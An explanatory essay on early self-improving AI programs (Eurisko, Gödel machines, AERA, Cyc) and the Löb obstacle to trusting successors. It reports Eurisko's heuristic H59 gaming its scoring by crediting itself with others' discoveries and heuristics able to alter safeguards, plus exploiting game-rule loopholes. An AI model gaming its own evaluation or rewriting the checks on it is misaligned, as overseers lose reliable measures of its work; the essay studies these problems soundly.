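A heuristic's Worth determined whether it survived, so Eurisko depended on assigning Worth properly. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but at first couldn't work out what made it so good. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another part of the program made a valuable conjecture.

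He found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could change any safeguard he put there. In the end he set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

In what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised" experiment, Eurisko produced a stranger heuristic, which was to eliminate every heuristic the machine had made. That included this one, which Eurisko happened to eliminate early, ending the problem.

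H59 was a variation that happened to score well, and Eurisko kept whatever scored well, so no understanding was involved. A machine that can edit its own scoring will tend to find such variations wherever they are easier to reach than real improvements. Lenat's fix worked, but it meant giving up on a program that could change all of itself, since only a person could improve the protected part.

### The Traveller tournaments

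Eurisko's best-known success was in *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules took up more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 parameters and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so nobody could try every design. The makers had modeled the game on a computer and concluded that the best fleet had about 20 very large ships. Most human players agreed, and Lenat gave Eurisko a starting fleet of this kind.

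He also entered 146 records by hand to describe the game. Eurisko then made variations on the fleet and had them fight simulated battles of 2 to 30 minutes each, about 10,000 in all by Johnson's account. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser and turned the differences into design rules, which guided the next variations. The variations were random at first, but then patterns appeared. For example, more ships and more armor were better. One general rule was to choose a value near the extreme but not at it, so the final fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100.

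Other ideas came by accident. In one battle, the opponent could not completely destroy an otherwise terrible fleet because it included a tiny, unarmored, very agile boat that no weapon could hit. Eurisko made such a boat a standard part of its fleets. It later found a ship that was useless for most purposes but could shoot down such boats, in case an opponent had one.

Lenat, who had never played the game, took the fleet to the national tournament in July 1981. A typical opponent sank about 15 of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange of fire and lost 5 of its own 20. After four exchanges the opponent had one ship left and Eurisko had 46. Most opponents resigned early, and Eurisko won the tournament.

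The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and, Lenat told Johnson, announced the final version only about a week before the event. A week would not have been enough in the first year, but many of the general rules Eurisko had learned still applied, and it won again, this time with fast ships that had no armor. The organizers then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, and he did not enter again.

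The second win is good evidence that the program had learned something reusable, but two things limit what the wins show. First, Lenat read the results every morning, threw out heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit 60/40 between himself and the program, and stressed that neither could have won without the other. Second, most of what Eurisko found were loopholes. Under the rules, for example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat didn't mind, since the aim was to win. Still, Eurisko searched for whatever scored best, and it found gaps in the game's rules in much the same way as H59 found one in its own scoring.

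### What it did elsewhere, and how it stopped

Lenat tried Eurisko in several other fields. In elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours of running, and 200 of them were interesting. These included 11 valuable new heuristics and 7 useful new kinds of slot. But Lenat reported "sadly" that it found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. In circuit design, where about one candidate in 500 was interesting, it found a simple device that computes two logical functions at once.

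Lenat also gave Eurisko records for 200 common functions of Lisp, the language it was written in. This was the closest it came to editing its own source code. Lisp has two tests for equality, a fast one called EQ and a more general one called EQUAL. Eurisko worked out that EQ is a special case of EQUAL, then went through its own code swapping one for the other. Most swaps to EQUAL were useless and most swaps to EQ introduced bugs, but a few improved the program. Eurisko also exposed a small bug in the Lisp system, which the system's maintainers fixed. At another point it learned to overwrite data that Lisp relied on, and so could destroy the environment it was running in. Lenat concluded that large programs are in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", where almost any random change causes an error.

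Lenat was still planning new work on Eurisko in 1983, mostly on circuits and on finding new kinds of slot, and the program had no moment of failure like AM's. But its new heuristics were never enough to keep it going without him. In 1984 he started Cyc, having decided that such programs stop making discoveries because they contain too little knowledge about the world.

### Why AM and Eurisko worked, and whether they did

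In 1984 Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, explained AM's early success in a way that made it look partly like luck. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp and made new concepts by changing the code. Its definition of "a set of sets", for example, checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gives "a list of lists", which also makes sense. Lisp is so close to mathematics that many small changes of this kind give a meaningful concept. The same method produced garbage when Lenat first applied it to heuristics, because Lisp is not similarly close to them.

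This suggests another reason for AM's decline. As it built concepts on top of other concepts, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and random changes to half a page of Lisp are much less likely to make sense. So AM may have stalled because its heuristics didn't suit numbers, because its definitions had become too long, or both. Nobody ran the experiments that would have shown which. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich counted AM as a success in that its behavior was new and interesting, but as a methodological failure because no follow-up studies established what had caused its successes and failures.

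Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) had gone further, using AM as an example of AI research in which an impressive performance hides obscure techniques. In their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted, they warn that the written theory behind a program may not match what the program does, and that readers then accept the theory because the program works. AM's published theory was that a simple control mechanism and a large set of general heuristics produced its results, but the thesis described many of the heuristics only in vague English. Lenat accepted much of the criticism. Several rules that the thesis listed separately were a single block of code in the program, so it really had about 150 rules, some of them very big. He maintained that the control mechanism was as simple as he had described it and that the rules were the complicated part.

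Ken Haase at MIT tried to find out by rebuilding parts of both programs. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) concluded that a discovery program keeps going only if it can use its new concepts to build further ones. Suppose it starts with *n* concepts and makes new ones by combining at most *k* at a time. If it can't reuse the new concepts, it can make roughly *n^k* combinations before it runs out. If it can, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with each round.

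He found that AM broke this cycle at its most famous step. AM had a test for whether two lists are identical and another for whether they have the same length. One of its heuristics looked for a standard form that would turn the second test into the first. It found one by replacing every item in a list with the same token, T, so that any list of three things becomes T, T, T. Lenat named these rows of Ts "numbers". In the program they were only a special kind of list, with no internal structure for the heuristic to work on, and AM never used that heuristic again. So some of the meaning in AM's discoveries came from the person reading them, as Lenat and Brown also suspected.

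Others could not check any of this directly, because Lenat never published the code. It was in a password-protected part of Stanford's old computer archive until his death in 2023. A programmer who uses the name White_Flame then found it and reported the find in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Another user has since got Eurisko running with almost no changes, and *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for running it. The follow-up work that Dietterich asked for is now possible, about forty years later.

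### The Gödel machine: changing only what it can prove

Eurisko accepted changes based on a score that could be wrong. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts a change only when it has a mathematical proof that the change is worth making. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a computer that runs a program *p* with two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other, a proof searcher, looks for a new program, called *switchprog*, and a proof that running *switchprog* now would be better than continuing with *p*. When it finds both, it runs *switchprog*, which may rewrite any of *p*, including the proof searcher. The only things *switchprog* cannot change are a few that belong to the hardware, such as the clock.

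To prove anything about itself, the machine needs a description of itself. Schmidhuber supplies this as a set of axioms, statements that the proofs may take for granted. They cover:

- how each hardware instruction changes the contents of memory
- the complete initial program, including the axioms
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only a range of probabilities
- which inputs count as rewards, and what each action and computation costs
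- ordinary arithmetic, probability and logic
- the goal, in the form of a utility function.

A program can in principle contain a complete description of itself, though this may seem circular. Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own text.

A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

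Here *s* is the state of the machine, including its program, *Env* is the state of the environment, *r* is the reward at each step, *T* is the last step, and *E* stands for the expected value. The theorem that triggers a rewrite compares two futures from some moment *t*:

u(switch to *switchprog* at *t*) > u(keep running *p* at *t*)

The time spent searching for proofs counts against both. The moment *t* has to be slightly in the future, because checking the proof takes time and the machine must be in the state the proof describes when it switches. The machine has a similar problem when it reads its own memory, because reading changes some of the contents.

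Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". While the machine runs its current program, *p*, it keeps searching for rewrites, so the value of keeping *p* already includes the chance that it might find a better one later. If the machine can prove that switching now is better than keeping *p*, it has therefore also proved that switching is better than waiting. This rules out a common fault of step-by-step improvement, where taking a small gain now prevents a larger one later.

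The result means only that taking *switchprog* beats waiting, given the machine's axioms, utility function and search method, not that *switchprog* is the best possible program. If the axioms misdescribe the world, the machine can make a bad change on the basis of a valid proof. The theorem also covers only rewrites that the machine finds, so a Gödel machine that never proves anything useful, and therefore never changes, still satisfies it.

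### Why useful proofs are hard to find

Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, so a Gödel machine must miss some helpful changes because it can't prove that they help. Schmidhuber doesn't see this as a problem, because people can't find a proof either if none exists. But people mostly improve programs without proofs. They try a change, test it and keep it if it seems to work. A Gödel machine can do this only if it first proves that acting on such tests is worthwhile.

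The amount of searching is a bigger problem. The proof searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, and gives each one a share of the time that depends on its length. Schmidhuber shows that if a program *w* finds the proofs in *f* steps, the search takes at most a constant times *f*/*P*(*w*) steps, where *P*(*w*) is *w*'s share of the time. He calls this an optimal order of complexity because 1/*P*(*w*) doesn't depend on how hard the problem is.

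But it can be enormous. Suppose the programs are written with ten possible instructions and the right one is 20 instructions long. Its share is 1 in 10²⁰. Even if it needed only a thousand steps, the search would take about 10²³ steps, and a computer that does a billion steps a second would need around three million years. Twenty instructions is very short for a program that proves something interesting about a complex machine in a complex world.

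Schmidhuber replies that some useful proofs should be easy. The machine only has to show which of the two utilities is larger, not calculate them. If a change doubles the speed of a routine in the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that the change is worth making without knowing much about anything else. His other example is a machine that begins with a very slow general method, in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. A short proof could show that it should stop preparing and press the lever. Once the machine has sped up its own search, it may be able to find harder proofs.

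These examples are convincing, but they are simple because the benefit of the change is obvious. A new way of forming concepts, or Yudkowsky's better memory algorithm, would help in some situations and not in others, and nobody knows how to prove that such a change is beneficial overall in a world like ours. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* places Gödel machines among the theoretical endpoints that researchers described decades before any system could plausibly attempt them. More recent projects that borrow the name have language-model agents edit their own code and judge the results by testing. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, describes one such project.

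### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A further difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Before a machine builds a successor, or rewrites itself so thoroughly that the result amounts to one, it has to be sure that the successor will pursue the same goals. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve the construction of another agent like itself, which would approve another in turn, as identical tiles cover a floor.

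The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It applies to any formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and to any statement, such as "whales are fish". The claim "if this system can prove that whales are fish, then whales are fish" only expresses confidence that the system's proofs are right. But Löb showed that if the system can prove this claim, it can also prove that whales are fish. So a system that can't prove that whales are fish can't prove that such a proof would be trustworthy.

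The proof uses a self-referring sentence. Let T be the system, and write □X for "T can prove X" and W for "whales are fish". Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if □S, then W". If T can prove S, it can also prove □S, and from the two it can prove W. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it can prove "if □S, then □W". Suppose T can also prove the harmless-sounding claim "if □W, then W". It can then prove "if □S, then W", which is equivalent to S. Since T can prove S, it can also prove □S, and therefore W.

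Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove, in T, that the action serves its goal. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but is faster or has better information. It can't predict what the successor will do, and if it could, it would have little need for one. It can prove only that each action the successor takes will have a proof in T that the action serves the goal. To approve the successor, it has to get from "T proves that this action serves the goal" to "this action serves the goal", for actions it hasn't examined. Löb's theorem blocks that step, so the machine can't approve even an exact copy of itself this way.

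One way around it is to give the first machine a stronger system: T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. The machine can then trust a successor that uses T. But that successor can trust only machines that use a system weaker than T, so each generation can prove less than the one before, whereas a seed AI is meant to improve with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but they considered the problem only partly solved, particularly for agents that reason with probabilities.

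Too much trust also causes trouble. In another problem that Yudkowsky described in 2013, a machine must press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. If the machine fully trusts its future self, it can reason that it will press the button later and so doesn't need to press it now. It can reason the same way every day after that and never press the button.

Schmidhuber's machine has to compare two expected utilities, not prove that everything its successor proves is true, so a change that makes the same routine run faster may pass without the machine having to consider whether its successor's proofs are true. Schmidhuber also points out that a proof in favor of a rewrite covers all the later rewrites that follow from it. But this makes each proof harder, because the machine has to establish something about later changes that it will accept only because its own system, or one like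 it, has proved them good. Löb's theorem is a reason to expect few such proofs for any change that affects how the machine reasons.

Later researchers on this problem have mostly tried to do without proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason in probabilities. Such an agent can be 99% confident in its successor's conclusions without having proved them all true. Armstrong did not show that these agents would approve successors like themselves. The paper sketches results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the particulars of its situation.

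It is less clear how much the obstacle matters in practice. People revise software and their own opinions without proving that the result will be trustworthy. A designer could also keep the most basic level of reasoning fixed and let the machine improve everything else, much as Lenat protected part of Eurisko. Proof could still matter because a self-improving machine might change itself many times. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, a billion changes would be expected to corrupt them a thousand times, and ordinary testing rarely gives even that much confidence in a single change. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the problem as how the original agent can trust that later generations will keep goals similar to its own.

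### AERA: growing from a small seed

Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University and their colleagues described AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) and *Bounded Seed-AGI* (2014). They wanted a machine that could handle tasks and environments its designers had not foreseen, and could do most of its own development. They thought such a machine had to begin with a "seed", a minimal set of instructions general enough to get it started in any of its intended environments.

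The seed contains a few top-level goals, a small vocabulary for the kinds of things the machine will encounter, and possibly some starting knowledge. AERA adds what it learns as models, small pieces of executable code that each link one pattern of events to another. For example, a model might say that if a hand holding a cube moves left, the cube moves left. AERA can run this model forward to predict where the cube will be, or backward to find an action that would move the cube left. Other models specify when a model applies, such as only while the hand is closed.

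AERA creates new models when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal unexpectedly. It searches recent events for a pattern that could explain what happened and writes one or more candidate models. It then tracks how often each model's predictions come true, relies more on the models that do well and drops those that do badly. This is a safer test than Eurisko's Worth, because a model can't raise its rating by being credited with another model's success. But the test measures only accuracy, so a model can rate well by predicting things that don't matter. AERA deals with this separately, by giving more computing time to reasoning that bears on its current goals.

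The models determine AERA's behavior, so adding or removing them changes its program. The designers insisted that the architecture be "semantically transparent", meaning that the machine can analyze the role of each of its parts as well as run them. AERA also records its own operations in the same form as events in the outside world, so it can build models of how its other models behave. The designers called the whole set of models autocatalytic, a term from chemistry for a process whose products help to produce more of the same, because AERA uses its models to make predictions and builds new models when those predictions fail.

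AERA's self-improvement is "bounded" partly because the machine stays within its own architecture. A hand-written program runs the models, extracts the patterns and divides up the computing time, and AERA doesn't rewrite that program. Most of what AERA does is what Yudkowsky calls weak self-improvement, in which a fixed improver works on a growing store of models. AERA's models of its own models are a step toward strong self-improvement, because they can affect how it uses what it learns.

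In the main test, an AERA-based agent called S1 observed two people in a mock television interview about recycling. The interviewer asked about objects made of materials such as aluminum, glass, plastic and wood, and both people spoke freely and pointed at things. S1 received their words and gestures as they happened. Its seed gave it the general goals of an interviewer and an interviewee and a small vocabulary of concepts, but no grammar.

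S1 then took part in interviews with a person. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* (2014) reports that it had learned to use about 100 words in many kinds of sentence. It could also point at an object while speaking and use "it" for something already mentioned. This was an unusual result for a system that had been told nothing about sentence structure and had learned by watching one kind of conversation rather than from a large body of text.

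The experiment is weaker evidence about self-improvement. The interview had a small vocabulary and a predictable format, and the seed already contained the goals of both participants. Knowing those goals is a large part of knowing how to conduct an interview. The experiment tested whether S1 could learn the task, but not whether learning it made S1 better at learning the next thing, which recursive self-improvement would require.

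Thórisson's group has since released an open-source version, OpenAERA, and used it to study causal reasoning, analogy and a system's ability to explain its own decisions. Much of this work uses small simulated tasks, such as picking up and moving simple objects with a hand. The work extends what the models can represent and how the system reasons with them, but programmers still write and improve the program that runs the models.

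## Cyc and the case for entering knowledge first

Cyc combines a large knowledge base of common sense, written mostly by hand, with a program that draws conclusions from it. Lenat began it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and his company Cycorp has developed it since 1995. He thought that Eurisko's methods had probably been good enough, but that the program had lacked knowledge.

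### Why a program that knows little learns slowly

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) begins its argument with a program called Dendral. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, helped build it in the 1960s to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In one problem, Dendral had to find how 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom fit together. Geometry alone left 42,867,912 possibilities. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form reduced these to 14,715,814, and rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrometer reduced them to 1,284,792. Adding basic chemistry left 1,074,648. When the programmers added rules for reading a second instrument, only one candidate remained.

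With one candidate left, it no longer matters how cleverly a program searches. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that a computer with 43 million processors could also speed up a blind search, but that asking chemists what they knew was easier. They concluded that a program performs a hard task well mainly because of what it knows about that task.

The expert systems of the 1980s, which gave advice in narrow fields using hundreds or thousands of rules, supported this view, but they failed badly outside their fields. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. People in an unfamiliar situation use more general knowledge or an analogy. An engineer who doesn't know a circuit can look for a "leak", as if it carried water, or switch it off and on. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a machine would need very broad knowledge to do the same.

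They treated learning as another task that requires knowledge. A program that knows little has trouble telling which of its new ideas are worth keeping, so it wastes most of its effort. They compared AM and Eurisko to a campfire that dies out because it is small and too far from the trees. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat called the lack of a knowledge base like Cyc "the major bottleneck to automated knowledge acquisition".

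The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence from Dendral. Dendral's makers added knowledge one piece at a time and counted the candidates after each addition. Nobody gave Eurisko more common-sense knowledge to see whether it would keep going. AM's decline also has other plausible explanations, such as the growing length of its definitions.

Babies are also a problem for the argument, since they seem to start with no knowledge and still learn a great deal. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that evolution has given babies brains well suited to learning simple facts about the world, and senses that already pick out edges, shapes and motion. That is reasonable, but it implies that a learner with the right structure does not need a large store of statements, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than to theirs.

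### From typing to reading to discovery

Their plan had three stages. People would first enter a broad knowledge base by hand. Once it was large enough, the system would learn by reading books and databases, faster than people could type in knowledge. After it had learned everything that people know, it would have to make discoveries through its own research projects.

Lenat and Feigenbaum drew this as a set of curves, but a simple formula shows what the plan depends on. Let *K* be the number of statements in the system. Suppose that people add *c* statements a year and that the system learns *rK* more by itself, in proportion to what it already knows:

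growth of *K* per year = *c* + *rK*

The system adds statements faster than people do once *K* passes *c*/*r*. If people add 100,000 statements a year, that happens at a million statements when *r* is 0.1 and at 100 million when *r* is 0.001. If the system can't read, *r* stays close to zero and no realistic amount of typing is enough.

In Yudkowsky's terms this is weak self-improvement, because the store of knowledge grows while the improver stays the same. But Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed that strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge, which a simple standard program could apply. *CYC*, an early plan for the project by Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, said that the knowledge base would include methods for reasoning over it efficiently. If that had worked, adding the right knowledge would also have improved the reasoner, and Cyc could have moved toward strong self-improvement.

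The 1987 estimate was that Cyc needed fewer than a million frames, which are records much like Eurisko's. Entering them would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. One way to reach the figure of a million was to multiply 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky reached a similar number by assuming that people form four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Learning by reading might take another decade.

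Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed "overwhelming evidence" that knowledge gives programs their power, but only a "moderate basis" for the three stages. In the profile *Doug Lenat*, Lenat says that someone with a 2–10% chance of dramatically changing how the world works should take it.

Lenat and R. V. Guha, a senior member of the project, restated the case in 1993, in a reply to reviewers that Hanson later quoted. They called content "the bottleneck or chokepoint to achieving AI" and said that work on architecture and representation could bring only limited progress without it. They had improved Cyc's code only when new content made it necessary.

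### What people enter, and how Cyc reasons with it

Cyc's name comes from "encyclopedia", but the team soon found that the facts in an encyclopedia were less important than what its writers assumed every reader knew. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that the wet head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. A Cyc employee writes down that horses have heads, then looks for the most general version that is still usually true, such as "animals have heads". The employee also enters that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life, and doesn't share it with another animal.

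Almost all such statements are true only by default, and people can enter exceptions, exceptions to the exceptions, and so on. When Cyc finds arguments on both sides of a question, it usually gives more weight to the more specific one. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc gives more weight to the argument that he speaks Basque.

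Cyc's formal language, CycL, is a form of logic. It can distinguish "every Swede has a king" from "every Swede has a mother", which look alike in English. If *y* stands for any Swede, the two are roughly:

(∃*x*)(∀*y*) king(*x*, *y*)

(∀*y*)(∃*x*) mother(*x*, *y*)

In the first, one *x* is king to every *y*. In the second, each *y* has a mother, but not necessarily the same one. CycL can also express beliefs about beliefs and describe what the reasoning program is trying to do at a given moment.

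Each statement in Cyc belongs to a context, which Cyc's makers call a microtheory. All the statements in a context share its assumptions, so those in the context for 2023 don't each have to mention the year. Contexts also let Cyc hold statements that would otherwise contradict each other. For example, the *Star Wars* context can include several Jedi while the real-world context includes a statement that there are none. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, and rules for deciding when a conclusion from one also holds in another.

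Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. The question is whether the person is smiling. One of the rules is that people love their children:

(∀*x*)(∀*y*) ((is-a(*x*, Person) ∧ parent(*x*, *y*)) ⇒ loves(*x*, *y*))

In words, whenever a person *x* has a child *y*, *x* loves *y*. With five more rules, the argument goes as follows:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, so the parent loves her.
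2. Someone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing, so the parent knows that the daughter is walking.
3. She has never walked before, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the parent is happy.
5. When something makes people happy they smile, so the parent is smiling.

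The program works by contradiction. It assumes that the parent isn't smiling, combines this with the rules, and derives two statements that can't both be true. The logic is sound, but five of the rules have exceptions, so the result is a strong argument and not a proof. If each of the five held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 77% of the time, and longer chains would be less reliable still.

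A general method for proving theorems in a language as expressive as CycL takes far too long with tens of millions of statements, so Cyc also keeps statements in other forms that suit faster, specialized reasoners. One of these works out in advance which things lie inside which others, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without tracing a chain from city to state to country. Another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

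### Forty years of work

*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that the system had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements after roughly 100 person-years of work. By 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus, the project had taken four decades and 2,000 person-years, and Cyc had tens of millions of statements. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the number of statements at about 30 million and the cost at $200 million. The project took ten times the labor and four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum had estimated.

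These figures allow a rough check of whether Cyc's existing knowledge made it much easier to add more. The project produced about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995, and about 15,000 over its whole history. The comparison is crude, since statements vary and much of the labor went into software and customers' projects. Each statement also seems to have taken much less labor after 2015. But if Cyc's learning had accelerated sharply, the increase would be far larger.

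In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc more or less finished and turned to selling it. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system to help the Cleveland Clinic, an Ohio hospital group, find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to explain why it selected each patient.

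Lenat died in 2023. Liu concluded in April 2025 that the project had failed, because the long-promised stage in which Cyc would learn by reading and experimenting never came. There is no public sign in 2026 that this has changed. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because Cyc is a closed system.

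It is harder to say what the failure proves. Guha and Lenat wrote in 1990 that a failure might show whether and how the symbolic approach was flawed. The philosopher Jack Copeland replied in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* that the project might collapse simply because the task was so difficult, and teach people little. That is close to what happened, because Cycorp published few results that outsiders could check and the later stages of the plan never got a real test.

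### Why a larger Cyc is not a better reasoner

Cyc has a clear advantage over a neural network as material for self-improvement, because people and programs can read what it contains. Cyc can also list every rule and fact behind an answer and where each came from. If someone changed the entry on whales to classify them as fish, one of Cyc's tools could list existing statements that seem to conflict with the change, which nobody can do from the weights of a language model.

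Adding statements to Cyc does not change its reasoning program. If someone enters a hundred new facts about whales, Cyc can answer more questions about whales, but it searches for the answers in the same way and has more statements to search.

Cyc's developers originally planned to put reasoning methods into the knowledge base, but much of its speed has come from specialized reasoners that they added. When Cyc gets the right answers too slowly in a new field, the team shows its chain of reasoning to human experts and asks how they avoid so many steps. The team often turns the answer into a new reasoner, sometimes with its own notation. This improves the reasoning Cyc would use to improve itself, and it is possible because people can read Cyc's reasoning, but people supply the ideas and do the programming.

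To do that work itself, Cyc would need a lot of knowledge about programming and its own design, and facts about horses and barns don't help much with either. Cyc does manage its own reasoning to some extent, by setting time limits, interrupting a reasoner that takes longer than expected, and not calling one that is bound to be too slow.

Cyc kept its general theorem prover as a last resort for queries that no specialized reasoner could answer. Lenat says his team eventually noticed that the prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. They quietly turned it off around 2013, and Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. The failures were easy to count, but people had to notice the pattern and decide what to do. Eurisko would probably have lowered the Worth of a heuristic with that record.

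Even the growth of the knowledge base depends on human judgment. People check by hand whether each statement is usually true, how general it should be, and which contexts it belongs in. Suppose an employee writes that different horses don't share a leg. A tool helps the employee generalize this, step by step, to the rule that different physical objects don't share physical parts. The employee should stop there, because different objects often do share an owner, a price or a country of origin. A system that extended itself would have to stop at the right point on its own, which takes much of the common sense it is still acquiring. Cycorp also tried larger teams, but their total output generally fell, partly because their work was less coherent.

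A system that changes itself also needs a way to tell whether it has become better. The number of statements in Cyc measures only its size. The number of conclusions it can draw is a worse measure, because Cyc could derive tens of billions of new ones in a single step of reasoning, and a false rule can add as many as a true one. If Cyc is given the false rule that whales are fish, it can conclude that blue whales, sperm whales and every individual whale have gills.

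A set of test questions is more useful, but it covers only a tiny part of common sense, and a change that improves the answers to those questions may make the system worse elsewhere. Eurisko could at least be scored on the battles it won in the Traveller game, and even so, one of its heuristics began listing itself as the source of discoveries it hadn't made. Nobody has a comparable score for common sense as a whole.

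### Attempts to have Cyc add to itself

Cycorp tried to have Cyc take over part of the data entry, with modest results. Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues reported in 2005 that after twenty years Cyc had enough common sense to help add to its own knowledge. In 2006 Cycorp tested a system that turned English sentences into CycL and used Cyc to check them, and human reviewers judged about half of the resulting statements correct. In 2009 researchers used simple text-matching methods to propose new entries, had Cyc check those too, and enlarged the common-sense knowledge in a research version of Cyc by 30%.

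An error rate of one in two is low enough to save a typist some work but too high for a system that builds on its own conclusions. These projects also did not change the reasoner, so even complete success would have been weak self-improvement.

Cyc's main obstacle was reading. Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued that a program needs a huge store of common sense to understand ordinary text, so the first stage of the plan would make the second possible. Thirty-six years later, Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc's grasp of natural language was often not good enough, and certainly not as good as ChatGPT's. In the formula above, *r* had stayed small, while language models had learned to handle text without a hand-written knowledge base.

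Lenat and Marcus therefore proposed having a language model read text and translate its sentences into rough CycL. Cyc would correct the translations and check whether it could already prove or disprove each one. They had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, translate a question asking whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain day in 2022. The result looked right at first, but it left out "you", got several terms wrong, and made the date the thing that touched the blue object. They still thought it might be a better starting point for Cyc than plain English. Models have improved a lot since GPT-3, so the translation should now be much easier, but someone would still have to judge which of the new statements should be added to Cyc.

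### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the meaningless symbols

In late 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat had built Eurisko "before he started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson answered on December 1 with a post called "I Heart Cyc". He thought it odd to admire Lenat's program so much but dismiss the lesson Lenat drew from it. According to Hanson, the lesson was that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If so, a sudden jump in intelligence from a better design was less likely than Yudkowsky believed.

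Hanson didn't expect Cyc to produce human-level AI soon, and he listed common complaints about it, including its secrecy and its focus on answering questions rather than acting. But he thought no other source matched its size, scope and integration. If knowledge was nearly as important as Lenat believed, he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, even if they translated it into another form.

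Yudkowsky replied that any supposed AI could be tested by replacing all the English names in it with random symbols and seeing what it can still do. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc might still count and check simple sets of axioms for consistency, but he called the rest of it "bogus". Cyc also lacked probabilistic reasoning, decision theory, senses and any means of acting. He wouldn't fear it even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon.

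Hanson answered that conversation is a kind of action. If someone replaced every word a person spoke or heard with a new random symbol, the person could no longer converse, so the test is a terrible way to measure the knowledge that conversation requires.

Yudkowsky then turned to chimpanzees, whose minds he considered far more sophisticated than Cyc. He said a chimpanzee can learn to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" without understanding that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that no chimpanzee can learn. He thought researchers should develop whatever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be that ability, though he thought nobody knew.

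Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly talking about different tests. If someone consistently renames everything inside Cyc, so that "loves" becomes G23 and "smiling" becomes G88, Cyc can still reason about the parent as before, but its conclusion now contains G88, and people have lost the labels that told them what it was about. Yudkowsky objects that only those labels ever connected the symbol with smiles, since Cyc has never seen one. Hanson's test also scrambles the words that pass between the speaker and everyone else, which would leave any speaker unable to communicate.

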